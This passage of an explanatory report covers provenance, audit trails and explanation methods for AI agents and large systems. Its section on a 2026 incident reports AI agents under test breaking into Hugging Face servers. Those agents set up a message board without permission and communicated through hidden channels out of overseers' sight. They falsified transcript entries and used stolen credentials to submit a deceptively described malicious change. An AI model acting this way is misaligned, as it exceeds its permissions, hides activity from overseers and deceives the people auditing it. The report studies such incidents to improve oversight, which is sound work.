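| Inference | The amount is settled, so look up the bank account |

The false observation appears directly below the text that contradicts it, so a reviewer could spot the mistake without reading the other steps.

The record also supplies the missing information about authority: who delegated the task, what permissions the agent has, and the chain of people and systems through which it received them. If the agent searched a collection of documents, the record identifies the passages it received, not everything it could have looked up.

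When the agent changes its plan, it stores the new version with the step that prompted the change. In the database example, the agent planned to check several possible causes in order. It ruled out a fault in the system that translates names into network addresses, then found that the listener on one machine was not running. It revised its plan to focus on that machine and found that the machine had run out of memory. The final entry cites steps 2, 3 and 4 as evidence and lists step 1 only as the reason for rejecting another explanation. This resembles a justification record, except that the agent itself writes the links.

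Because every record has the same fields, an organisation could search thousands of them at once. It could check, for instance, how often experts disagree with the agent's conclusion when the agent reports low confidence. It could also give a new model the tool results from an old case and compare the two models' conclusions at each step. The building firm could then test whether a newer model reads the balance correctly, without paying anybody. Such a replay works only while the new model makes tool calls whose results are in the record.

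Vispute and Kadam have not yet published tests of how well the record works in practice. They also acknowledge its main weakness, that the agent reports its own reasons and might fill the fields with plausible but empty text. They compare the record to doctors' case notes, which are also self-reported but still useful for audits. The comparison is fair for an error like the misread invoice, where a reviewer can check the note against a document. It is weaker for the intent field, because nothing else in the record shows what the agent was trying to do.

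### Working back from a complaint or a question

A truth maintenance system needs a contradiction before it can look for the assumptions responsible, and a user's complaint can provide one. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system developed at Amazon that searches transcripts for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a correction or a user who keeps rephrasing the same request, and traces each one to its cause.

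Suppose the clerk in the Marsh Joinery case replies, "We only owed them 640." TRACE would proceed as follows.

1. One model detects the complaint.
2. Another works out the difference between what the user expected and what the agent did, here 640 and 1,840.
3. The same model reads the transcript from the end to the beginning, looking for the earliest step that is inconsistent with the user's correction. The payment contains 1,840 and so does the note, but the invoice lists a balance of 640. The error therefore entered at step 3.
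4. A third model treats this finding as a hypothesis. It opens the documents and instructions that the agent used, checks whether they are wrong, and recommends a correction for a person to approve.

In tests on 60 artificial transcripts with complaints, TRACE reportedly identified the faulty step 72.7% of the time and included it among its top three candidates 85% of the time. No whole number of transcripts out of 60 gives 72.7%, so that figure may come from a subset or an average over several runs. TRACE recommended the right kind of correction to the right file in 82% of cases. This rate is higher than 72.7% because the last model often recovered from an earlier mistake.

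Reading the files helped the model most when the fault was in the agent's reference documents. The model then had to decide whether to correct an outdated passage or add a missing one. It chose correctly 83% of the time when it could read the files, and 33% when it could not. A transcript often doesn't show which change is needed, because the user's correction looks much the same whether the passage is outdated or missing.

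The artificial transcripts contained six kinds of fault, all in what the agent received or retrieved, including outdated instructions, missing information and searches that failed to find the right document. The test therefore does not show how well TRACE would handle the Marsh Joinery case, where the agent misread a correct invoice. The method also depends on a complaint, and in this case it may not get one. The clerk received a message that the agent had settled the invoice, and a supplier that has received 1,200 too much has little reason to object.

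An auditor may also want to examine an action that nobody has complained about. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues point out in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) that a single action can have several origins, depending on what the auditor asks. If an agent cancels a flight, the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it was allowed to, while the booking number comes from the customer's first message. A method that looks for the single most important step would leave out at least one of these origins.

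The method therefore starts from a question in ordinary language, such as "Where did the booking number come from?" It gives a small model the transcript and a choice between what the agent did and an alternative that leaves out the detail in question. It then calculates how sensitive this choice is to each word in the transcript, and gives more weight to words related to the question. Three small models each rank the steps. If they agree on the top step, the method selects it. Otherwise, another small model chooses among their leading candidates. None of this requires access to the model that runs the agent, which matters when a company rents that model over the internet.

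The table shows how often the method found the right source in a test of 1,041 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the larger models compared, answered the same questions from the transcript.

| Question | Small models combined | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy was this action based on? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this parameter come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to this action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
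| What led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The overall scores are close, but the models made very different errors. Claude often chose a general statement about the agent's abilities when the question was about a specific policy. The small models did badly on parameters, and in 73% of their parameter errors they picked a later mention of the value instead of its origin. In one case, an agent found a customer's postcode in an old order at step 12 and reused it at step 17, and the method wrongly named step 17 as the origin.

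An accountant investigating the Marsh Joinery payment would mainly want to know where 1,840 came from. Claude would have been the better choice for this, though it was still wrong about a third of the time. An answer that pointed to the invoice would lead the accountant to a page showing 1,840 as the total and 640 as the balance, while one that pointed to the note would not help much.

Finding the right source is sometimes a matter of judgement. A language model drafted the labels for this benchmark, and people reviewed them. For 17.6% of the questions, at least one reviewer objected to the labelled source, and in each case another source was plausible. Liu and colleagues also say that their method identifies evidence in the transcript, not causes within the model. If something else influenced the agent's model, the method would not find it.

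### Looking for a path back before the agent acts

Tracing an error after a payment has been sent cannot undo the payment. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a system, ProvenanceGuard, that uses provenance to decide whether an action should go ahead. It intercepts each tool call that would change something outside the agent, such as sending money or editing a file. It then looks for a path from the call back to the user's request, the tools' documentation and the results of earlier steps.

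It makes three checks, and blocks the call if any of them fails.

- **The tool.** If a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel and it calls a tool that sends money, the tool does not serve the request.
- **The parameters.** If the user wrote $30 and the agent enters $300, the figure has no source. The value does not have to appear word for word. An agent can derive $1,700 from two months' rent at $850. The system skips parameters that the agent is supposed to make up, such as the text of an email.
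- **The interpretation.** If the user only wrote "handle it" about a request for money, paying and declining are both reasonable. The agent should therefore ask which one the user wants. The model that makes this check does not see the proposed action, so that it won't simply look for reasons to approve it.

She and her colleagues tested the system using each of 11 language models to make the judgements. They compared it with a single prompt that asked the same models whether an action matched the user's intent.

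| | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions missed, where requests lacked information | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Bad actions missed, in office tasks | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Successful office tasks interrupted | 31.2% | 13.0% |

A single prompt that described the three checks reduced the 44.3% to 14.7%, so much of the benefit came from telling the model what to look for, and the rest came from running the checks separately. She and colleagues found no significant increase in unnecessary interruptions where requests lacked information, but they had only 34 transcripts in which the agent had acted correctly. The transcripts also averaged only about two steps, so the results are little help in judging how well the checks catch errors that carry through many steps.

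The Marsh Joinery payment would probably pass two of the checks, because the payment tool suits the request and the figure of 1,840 comes from the invoice. The check on interpretation might catch the error if a model read the invoice afresh and concluded that the agent should pay 640. If that model made the same misreading, the payment would go through. And if Marsh Joinery had put the wrong balance on the invoice, the payment could pass all three checks, just as the lender's record of the refused loan was accurate throughout.

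### Calculating each party's responsibility

Several parties contributed to the overpayment. A company trained the model, a developer built the agent, and the building firm let it pay up to 2,000 without approval. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that records should make it possible to calculate each party's responsibility. They define a party's causal contribution as:

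contribution = probability of the harm − probability of the harm without that party's relevant decisions

Suppose the agent overpays in 80 of 100 replays. If the firm had required managers to approve every payment, they would have caught all but 20 of the overpayments, so the firm's contribution is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a typical model from another company would have led to 40 overpayments, the contribution of the company that trained this model is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

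Responsibility is then proportional to contribution, but only for parties that could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If the firm and the model's developer both could have foreseen it, the firm bears one and a half times as much responsibility as the developer. Any remainder goes to institutions that could have prevented the harm, for example through standards or monitoring, but did not. The formula doesn't determine the size of this remainder, so it cannot produce final percentages on its own.

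It also fails in a case like the refused loan. Either register entry alone was enough for the refusal, so registers A and B would each have a contribution of 0. Hu and colleagues include a rule that a party whose contribution was real and foreseeable cannot escape responsibility, but the rule covers only contributions above 0, so it would not apply to either register. Datta and colleagues' method for the false encryption key avoids this problem by looking for groups of actions that were sufficient together.

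Hu and colleagues call their measure of contribution a "theoretical anchor" that no one can observe directly. In their experiments, they instead tested whether a program can predict from an agent's first steps that it will fail, and found that it can, to a useful degree. In web tasks, the program linked repeated clicking to a failure risk of about 52%, and badly aimed searches to 51%. The researchers then attributed a badly aimed search to the developer of one of the agent's add-ons, for not setting limits on what to search. That may be right, but it is their judgement and does not follow from the prediction. A hard task might cause an agent both to search badly and to fail.

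Hu and colleagues respond to the objection that detailed records cost money and slow down useful products. They argue that lack of trust is what holds companies back, citing business surveys and research on self-driving cars. This is some evidence that trust matters, but not that these records would create it. They also respond to the objection that people with different values will never agree on how to weigh legal, moral and professional duties. Their reply here is more convincing: a disagreement about published weights is better than one hidden inside a decision.

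Their most practical proposal needs no probabilities. Before anyone uses an agent, the parties would list who maintains each component and what each maintainer has to do. The building firm would then at least know whom to contact about the misread invoice.

### Is the record true and complete?

All these methods depend on the transcript being genuine. Somebody who wanted to hide the misreading could change the stored invoice to list a balance of 1,840, and the payment would then look correct. A hash chain makes such changes easier to detect. Each entry in the chain includes a short fingerprint, called a hash, that a program calculates from the previous entry.

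Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. A simpler rule can show how the chain works: multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the amount in the new entry, and keep the last three digits.

| Entry | Amount | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Balance on the invoice | 640 | 0 × 7 + 640 = 640 | 640 |
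| 2. The agent's note | 1,840 | 640 × 7 + 1,840 = 6,320 | 320 |
| 3. The payment | 1,840 | 320 × 7 + 1,840 = 4,080 | 080 |

If someone changes the first amount to 1,840, its fingerprint becomes 840. Entry 2 still contains the old fingerprint, 640, so an auditor who repeats the calculation will notice the mismatch. Removing entry 2 would also break the chain, because the fingerprint stored in entry 3 would no longer match the entry before it.

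However, anyone who controls the whole log can recalculate its fingerprints. After the change to entry 1, the new fingerprints would be 840, 720 and 880, and the chain would be consistent again. Someone could also delete entry 3, since nothing after it depends on it. If the agent made a second payment that no program recorded, the chain would have no gap.

An outside witness solves the first two of these problems. Each time the software writes an entry, it sends the entry's fingerprint to an organisation outside the firm's control. This witness does not need to see the invoice or the payment. It can show that the third fingerprint was 080 if the firm later presents a chain ending in 880, or that there were three entries if the firm presents only two.

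The witness cannot detect the unrecorded payment because it never received a fingerprint for it. Detecting it requires a recorder that the agent cannot tamper with. Vispute and Kadam propose three. One sits between the agent and its tools and logs every request and reply, another logs each command before the computer runs it, and a third monitors files for changes. The agent can read these logs but cannot alter them. After each session, a script compares the logs with the agent's account and calculates how well they match. For example, it would detect a mismatch if the agent reported searching for data in Montreal when its tool call had specified Ashburn.

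| What happened | Hash chain alone | With a witness | With a witness and a separate recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changed entry 1 | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone changed entry 1 and recalculated the chain | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Someone deleted entry 3 | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The agent made a second payment and left it out | Missed | Missed | Detected, if the recorder covers payments |

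A recorder covers only the routes its designers thought of. If the agent reached the bank through a website that none of the three programs monitored, the payment would be missing from their logs too, but the bank's statement would still list it. The statement is also harder for the firm to alter than the logs of recorders it runs itself.

None of these measures would have exposed the original mistake. The agent reported that it had paid 1,840, and it had, so its account would match the separate logs. The hash chain would preserve, unchanged, the agent's note that Marsh Joinery was owed 1,840. To find the mistake, somebody would still have to compare that note with the invoice.

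## What happens when a system is too large for its record to be kept or read?

Comparing one agent's note with one invoice takes a minute or two. Checking records this way is much harder when a system produces millions of notes, or when its steps are the multiplications inside a neural network. A full record of such a system takes up a lot of space, often links a result to things that had no effect on it, and may be too long for anyone to read. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse.

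### The space a record takes up

Database researchers have measured some of the effects of record-keeping, including the two- to threefold slowdown with ProvSQL. Chothia and colleagues built a system that explains individual results of large calculations, and measured the running time it added for three kinds of task.

| Task | Extra running time with provenance |
|---|---|
| Deriving facts from two medical vocabularies | 29% to 44% |
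| Labelling connected points in two social networks | 84% to 188% |
| Matching pairs by preference in the same networks, one of them reduced | 316% to 358% |

The extra time depends partly on how efficient the original program was. The labelling program was already very fast, so building the indexes that tracing requires took up most of its running time with provenance. The medical program needed similar indexes anyway, so provenance added less.

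Chothia and colleagues state that the extra space a record needs grows in proportion to all the data the program handles, including intermediate results, though they give no figures in bytes. Intermediate results can far outnumber the inputs. The program derived 13 million facts from about 1 million in the medical vocabulary SNOMED CT, through 238 million separate derivations. A complete record would therefore contain about 230 derivations for every original fact.

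A neural network produces even more intermediate results. Suppose a language model has 80 layers, and each layer produces 8,192 two-byte numbers for every token. That makes 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB, per token. A long loan file and the model's reasoning about it might come to 10,000 tokens. The numbers would take up about 13 GB and the text about 40 KB, so the internal record would be more than 300,000 times as large as the text.

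This estimate leaves out the attention patterns, which researchers need for an attribution graph. Each pattern has one number for every pairing of a token with itself or an earlier token, which comes to about 50 million numbers for 10,000 tokens. If each layer has 64 patterns, storing them takes another 512 GB.

A lender could afford to store 13 GB of numbers for one disputed decision. Storing as much for 1,000 decisions a day would take nearly 5 million GB a year, even without the attention patterns, while the text of the same decisions would take up about 15 GB. Few lenders would have a reason to keep all the numbers, since an engineer can often regenerate them by replaying a decision.

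### Too many links

A record can also be too imprecise to help. Security investigators often work from a log of the files and network connections each program on a computer used. They turn it into a provenance graph, which they trace backwards to find how an intruder got in, or forwards to find what the intruder affected.

*SPARSE* (2024), which describes a tool for such investigations, counts a later event as dependent on an earlier one if the earlier event ended at the file or program where the later one began. For example, if an email program reads a message and then saves a file, the file depends on the message.

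The rule that each file depends on everything the program has read so far creates many false links when a program runs for a long time. Suppose a clerk leaves the email program open all day, and it reads 100 messages and saves one attachment after each. Each file came from one message, so there are 100 true links. Under the rule, the second file depends on the first two messages, the third on the first three, and so on. This gives 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 links, of which 98% are false.

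Suppose a spreadsheet program has also been open all day and then reads the files. Everything it saves after that appears to depend on every file it has read so far, and through them on nearly every message. Researchers call this dependence explosion. *HADES* (2024) points out that it can also spread between computers if investigators treat every network connection as a link. *ProGQL* (2025) attributes the problem to methods that rely mainly on the order of events.

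The resulting graphs are far too large for people to use. According to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025), a graph can have over a million links, while surveyed managers who handle security software said 10 to 100 would be ideal.

One remedy is to split a program's activity into units and link each output only to the inputs in the same unit. For the email program, a unit could be the time the clerk spends on one message, which would reduce the 5,050 links to the correct 100. Earlier methods required programmers to mark the units in the source code or heavily modify the program to record them. *ProPatrol* (2018) instead identifies units from the log, using knowledge of how each kind of application works. In a web browser, for instance, a unit is one open website.

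Splitting can remove true links as well as false ones. If the clerk copies a bank account number from the third message into a file while reading the sixtieth, the record may link the file only to the sixtieth message. If the number is wrong, an investigator would then look for the error in the sixtieth message instead of the third.

Another remedy is to keep the imprecise graph and filter it. In one attack that *SPARSE* analyses, a backward trace produced about 200,000 links, which the tool reduced to about 27 that it classed as suspicious. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey, warns that algorithms of this general kind can only lessen the problem. Some assume that an attack always involves unusual events, so an attacker can evade those algorithms by waiting a long time or adding intermediate steps.

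Filters for unusual events are even less suitable for finding ordinary errors. The duplicated cash delivery at Dalmellington consisted of events that Horizon recorded every day, and an agent that misreads an invoice does nothing unusual either. More detailed recording is, according to the survey, the fundamental solution to dependence explosion, but it makes the record larger.

### Reading the records of the Hugging Face attack

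In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators at the two companies had very different records to read.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. At ten seconds per entry, a person would have needed about 47 hours to read it once. The company had language models analyse the log to work out the order of events, list the passwords and keys involved, and distinguish real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

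Hugging Face first tried commercial models over the internet, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own computers. An organisation that relies on AI to read its records therefore needs to check in advance that the AI will process them. The log was also limited as evidence, because the company still did not know which model had driven the attack when it published its account on 16 July.

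OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, but these were much longer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what the agents had done and why. Two worked for METR, which tests AI models, and one for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

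The record included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if they averaged only 1 million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, to read them. The record also included 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Most were fragments of about 6,000 files, and the rest included some 63,000 messages. Many were strings of abbreviations that made little sense without context.

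The transcripts gave approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. The times of individual actions matter when many agents work at once, because one agent's action can have influenced another's only if it came first. OpenAI said it did not have enough time and computing power to reconstruct them. The researchers devised a way to estimate them and tested it against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

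The researchers had agents running OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, a second record that was too long for the researchers to check in full. These pages were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

Some of the analysis was wrong. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, when an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's software under an innocent description, the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive.

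GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no specific case of the model lying during the analysis, but could not rule it out. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available.

The record was incomplete and partly falsified. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the falsifications the researchers found were small tests. To estimate how much was missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

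A random sample of 100 entries works about as well for a record of a billion entries as for one of ten thousand, because its accuracy depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. It is useful for estimating proportions, such as how much of the record is missing. But if one misread document started a chain of errors, the sample would probably not include the entry for that document.

If people can read only part of a record, whoever selects that part can also affect what they conclude. On their first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. The researchers substantially expanded and revised their findings after the later visits.

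### Must a short explanation leave something out?

Better software might have made the transcripts easier to read, and more careful logging would have recorded the missing times. Some researchers think a deeper problem would remain, because any explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out part of how a large system works.

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that for some decisions of an advanced AI system, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. One of his examples is a mortgage lender whose neural network considers 100 facts about each applicant. If the lender lists all 100 facts and the network's weights, the applicant learns very little. If it names only the two most important facts, it leaves out the other 98 that contributed, and the network might have decided differently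 based on those two alone.

Yampolskiy also argues mathematically that some decisions have no complete explanation shorter than a full description of the decision and the model and data behind it. Such a description can be written as a sequence of binary digits, and no method can shorten every sequence without losing information. For example, there are eight sequences of three digits but only seven shorter ones (four with two digits, two with one, and the empty sequence), so the eight cannot each have their own shorter version. The same is true at any length, since there are 2ᴺ sequences of *N* digits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones.

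Yampolskiy considers limiting an AI system to decisions that it can explain, but these would not always be the best ones. He also considers having the system give its explanation to another AI system instead of a person, but he thinks the explanation would still be either inaccurate or too dependent on how the first system represents information.

Even an accurate explanation may be too difficult for people to follow. A chess program can justify sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves, which a strong player could check. But there is no limit to how long or complicated such a proof can be, and some would be too hard for anyone to check.

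The compression argument shows that some sequences cannot be shortened, but not that the sequences for real decisions are among them. Decisions made under the same policy have a lot in common, so they should be easier to compress than random digits. An applicant also only needs to know what determined her own result, not enough to rebuild the lender's model.

A short explanation is enough if the facts it leaves out could not have changed the result. Suppose the lender adds up points for 100 facts and refuses any applicant with a total below 0. An applicant loses 60 points for her debt payments. If the other 99 facts can add at most 50 points, the payments alone explain the refusal. If they can add up to 80 points, she also needs to know how she scored on them. A database's why-provenance leaves out rows on the same principle.

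When a program simply adds up points, the most that the other facts could contribute is easy to calculate. In a neural network, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others, so the same calculation may be enormous.

### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this difficulty on very small neural networks. They trained 151 networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

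The researchers then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. One way is to run the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but takes an enormous amount of calculation, even for a tiny network.

To find shorter proofs, the researchers studied how the networks worked. A network gives larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, then copies the number that receives the most. Information travels through the network by three paths. By examining these separately, the researchers proved that if a network correctly handles certain simple inputs containing no more than three different numbers each, it also correctly handles the more complicated ones. Even shorter proofs used more of this understanding but relied on worst-case assumptions about the details they left out.

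| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the three paths to test fewer inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism and skip more tests | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique that relies on understanding the mechanism | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks were equally accurate throughout, but the guarantee became weaker because the researchers had to assume the worst about anything they had not calculated or understood. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging explanations of neural networks, likewise describes a tradeoff between short proofs and strong guarantees.

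The last two rows show how understanding can help without making a proof longer. For example, suppose a program adds two numbers, each produced by a different part. If the input is 1, the parts produce 5 and 1, and if it is 2, they produce 1 and 5, so the total is always 6. Someone who knows only that each part produces at least 1 can guarantee a total of at least 2, but someone who also knows that both parts depend on the same input can guarantee 6 with almost no extra work.

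Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length tended to give stronger guarantees for networks that closely matched the simplified description. Because an inaccurate explanation led to a weaker guarantee, these proofs are a useful test of whether an explanation is faithful.

However, small errors can make a guarantee useless. The researchers tried to simplify several parts of the network separately, each with a small error. Because they did not know how the errors would combine, they had to assume the worst case. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation, understandable to people, of why such errors do not build up. If so, this would support a limited version of Yampolskiy's claim.

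*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate such proofs for larger models. A crosscoder is a second network that describes a model's internal values at many layers with a single set of features. In principle, a program could turn this description into a proof. The researchers tested the idea mainly on a small language model that writes children's stories. They obtained a meaningful guarantee for individual parts of the network, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model.

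One reason is that several features affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for only 30% of the features' combined strength. The researchers raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy by training the crosscoder differently. Simplifying the descriptions further made them less accurate.

These results support a weaker conclusion than Yampolskiy's. A short explanation of a large system usually loses some accuracy, but the size of the loss depends on how well people understand the system. Nobody has yet shown that people can understand a large language model well enough to keep the loss small.

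### Recording only what passes between components

The simplest response to the size problem is to store only what enters and leaves each component. For the 10,000-token loan decision, this means keeping 40 KB of text instead of at least 13 GB of internal values. This record is often enough to identify the faulty component. For example, if the lender's model received a register entry of 500 but wrote 700, the fault is in the model.

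The record does not show why the model made the mistake, so it does little to help an engineer fix it. Dividing the system into smaller components would let the engineer locate the fault more precisely, but it would also require storing more data.

Even a text-only record can be too long to read. OpenAI's transcripts contained none of the models' internal values, only text, and three people could not read them in six days.

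A record can also miss a connection the designers did not know about. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents used software for storing and installing program packages as a message board. Some also communicated through other routes, such as outside file-sharing services, so the main collection of messages was incomplete. METR's researchers could fill some of these gaps from the transcripts, but only because they knew to look for them.

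### Replaying on demand

Replay saves space by regenerating the internal values only if somebody questions a decision. For this to work, the arithmetic must be repeatable and the organisation must keep the model available.

METR's researchers could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevented anyone from replaying a decision to see whether the agent would have acted differently without a particular message.

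An agent's surroundings are also hard to reproduce. To replay one agent exactly, an engineer needs every message and tool result it received, in the same order. If the engineer changes one of its actions, the other agents' replies would probably change, and the engineer could no longer rely on the recorded ones.

Replay also doesn't reduce the amount of data to read. If an engineer replays the loan decision and saves all the internal values, the result is the same 13 GB that the lender avoided storing.

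### Explaining only the result in question

A system can reduce how much of the record people have to read by explaining one result at a time. Chothia and colleagues tested this on their program for labelling connected points, asking for explanations of 1,000 randomly chosen labels. Some explanations from a basic tracing method contained as many as a million links. An improved method returned explanations of three to five links, usually within ten milliseconds.

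The improvement relies on knowing what the program does at each step. A point keeps the smallest label it receives, and the larger ones have no effect on that choice, so the trace only has to follow the smallest. The short proofs about small neural networks similarly depended on understanding how the networks worked.

The method worked less well for matching pairs by preference, where each choice can depend on many rejected offers. Most explanations still took less than a second, but some required a hundred rounds of tracing. Explanations for the largest network could be enormous, so Chothia and colleagues excluded points with more than 1,000 links.

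The system has to keep its indexes up to date throughout the calculation so that it can answer questions quickly later, even though nobody may ever ask any. This work accounts for the extra running time in the first table.

A short explanation can also omit alternatives. For example, a program may explain why A and B have the same label by showing a path through C. If someone removes a false link between A and C, another path may still connect A and B, and in that case the label will not change. The two register entries behind the refused loan were alternatives in the same way.

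Finally, somebody must know which result to question. The loan applicant knows to question the lender's refusal. METR's researchers instead had seven broad questions, including how the agents' reasoning changed during the attack. They couldn't answer that by following a short chain of links, because the answer involved hundreds of agents over several days.

### Building from parts that can explain themselves

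The last response is to design the system so that every part records its own reasons. In Radul and Sussman's propagators, a part can use the properties of the operation it performs to keep its list of premises short. Suppose a lender multiplies an applicant's number of late payments, 0, by a penalty of 50 points. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so the part that does the multiplication needs to list only the number of late payments as a premise, whereas under the rule used for security logs it would also list the penalty.

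This avoids many of the false links in security logs, but it doesn't solve every problem of size. De Kleer's labels can grow exponentially. A program with a million steps also produces a million small explanations, which someone has to combine into an account that people can follow. XPLAIN used a tree of goals to do this, but its designer had to supply the goals and methods before the program ran.

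The main limitation is that every part must do something a person can describe. A propagator can output an explanation of a division because its programmer knows what division is. The weights of a neural network have no such descriptions, so a designer would have to treat a large model as a single part.

A lender could limit the damage by using a language model only to read figures from documents, and ordinary code to calculate the ratio and apply rule *r*. The code could then justify every step except the reading, which a clerk could check against the documents. The lender would lose any benefit from letting the model weigh everything in the file. Yampolskiy expects this kind of sacrifice from systems restricted to explainable decisions. The loss is small when the policy depends on a single ratio. But a model that looks for tumours in X-rays may rely on patterns that no one knows how to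 separate into describable steps, and a hospital might have to choose between a less accurate system and one it cannot fully explain.

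## Do people find more errors when they are shown the reasons?

A short, accurate explanation can fail to reveal an error because the reader may simply believe it. To find out how often this happens, researchers ask people to judge a program's answers, some of them wrong, with and without explanations. They measure how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones in each case. If both rates rise with explanations, the explanations have only made people more trusting. An explanation helps people find errors if it leads them to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

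### Early experiments

In early studies, people who saw explanations of a program's advice often made better decisions than people working alone. However, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the programs in those studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the program 75%, and the program alone 87%. The explanations might have helped only by persuading people to follow the program, which would have been more accurate on its own.

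Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the program were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw the program's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the review or gave a short argument for the answer to the logic question. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation.

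For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the program's answer made people more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the program was wrong, possibly because most people could easily see its mistakes.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that people accept wrong answers when checking them takes too much effort. They had 731 people work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, that path went through a wall.

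In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly change how many wrong suggestions people accepted. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people shown the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. The benefit disappeared when the researchers wrote the same path out in words ("left, up, right"), which takes much longer to follow. When they coloured the part of the path beyond the wall blue, the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong suggestions. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

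Most explanations have not worked as well as the highlighted path. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

An update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. They may not have caught more of its errors, however. In decision tasks, the AI was usually more accurate than the people, so an explanation that merely led them to follow the AI would also have improved their results. The finding is exploratory, and AI agents extracted the data from the papers with little human checking.

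### A language model's reasoning and sources

Two experiments with language models measured separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

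*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used mathematics and science problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The 125 participants had finished high school, but most could not solve such problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, in one of the five forms listed in the table.

| Task | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
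|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Exam problems | Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
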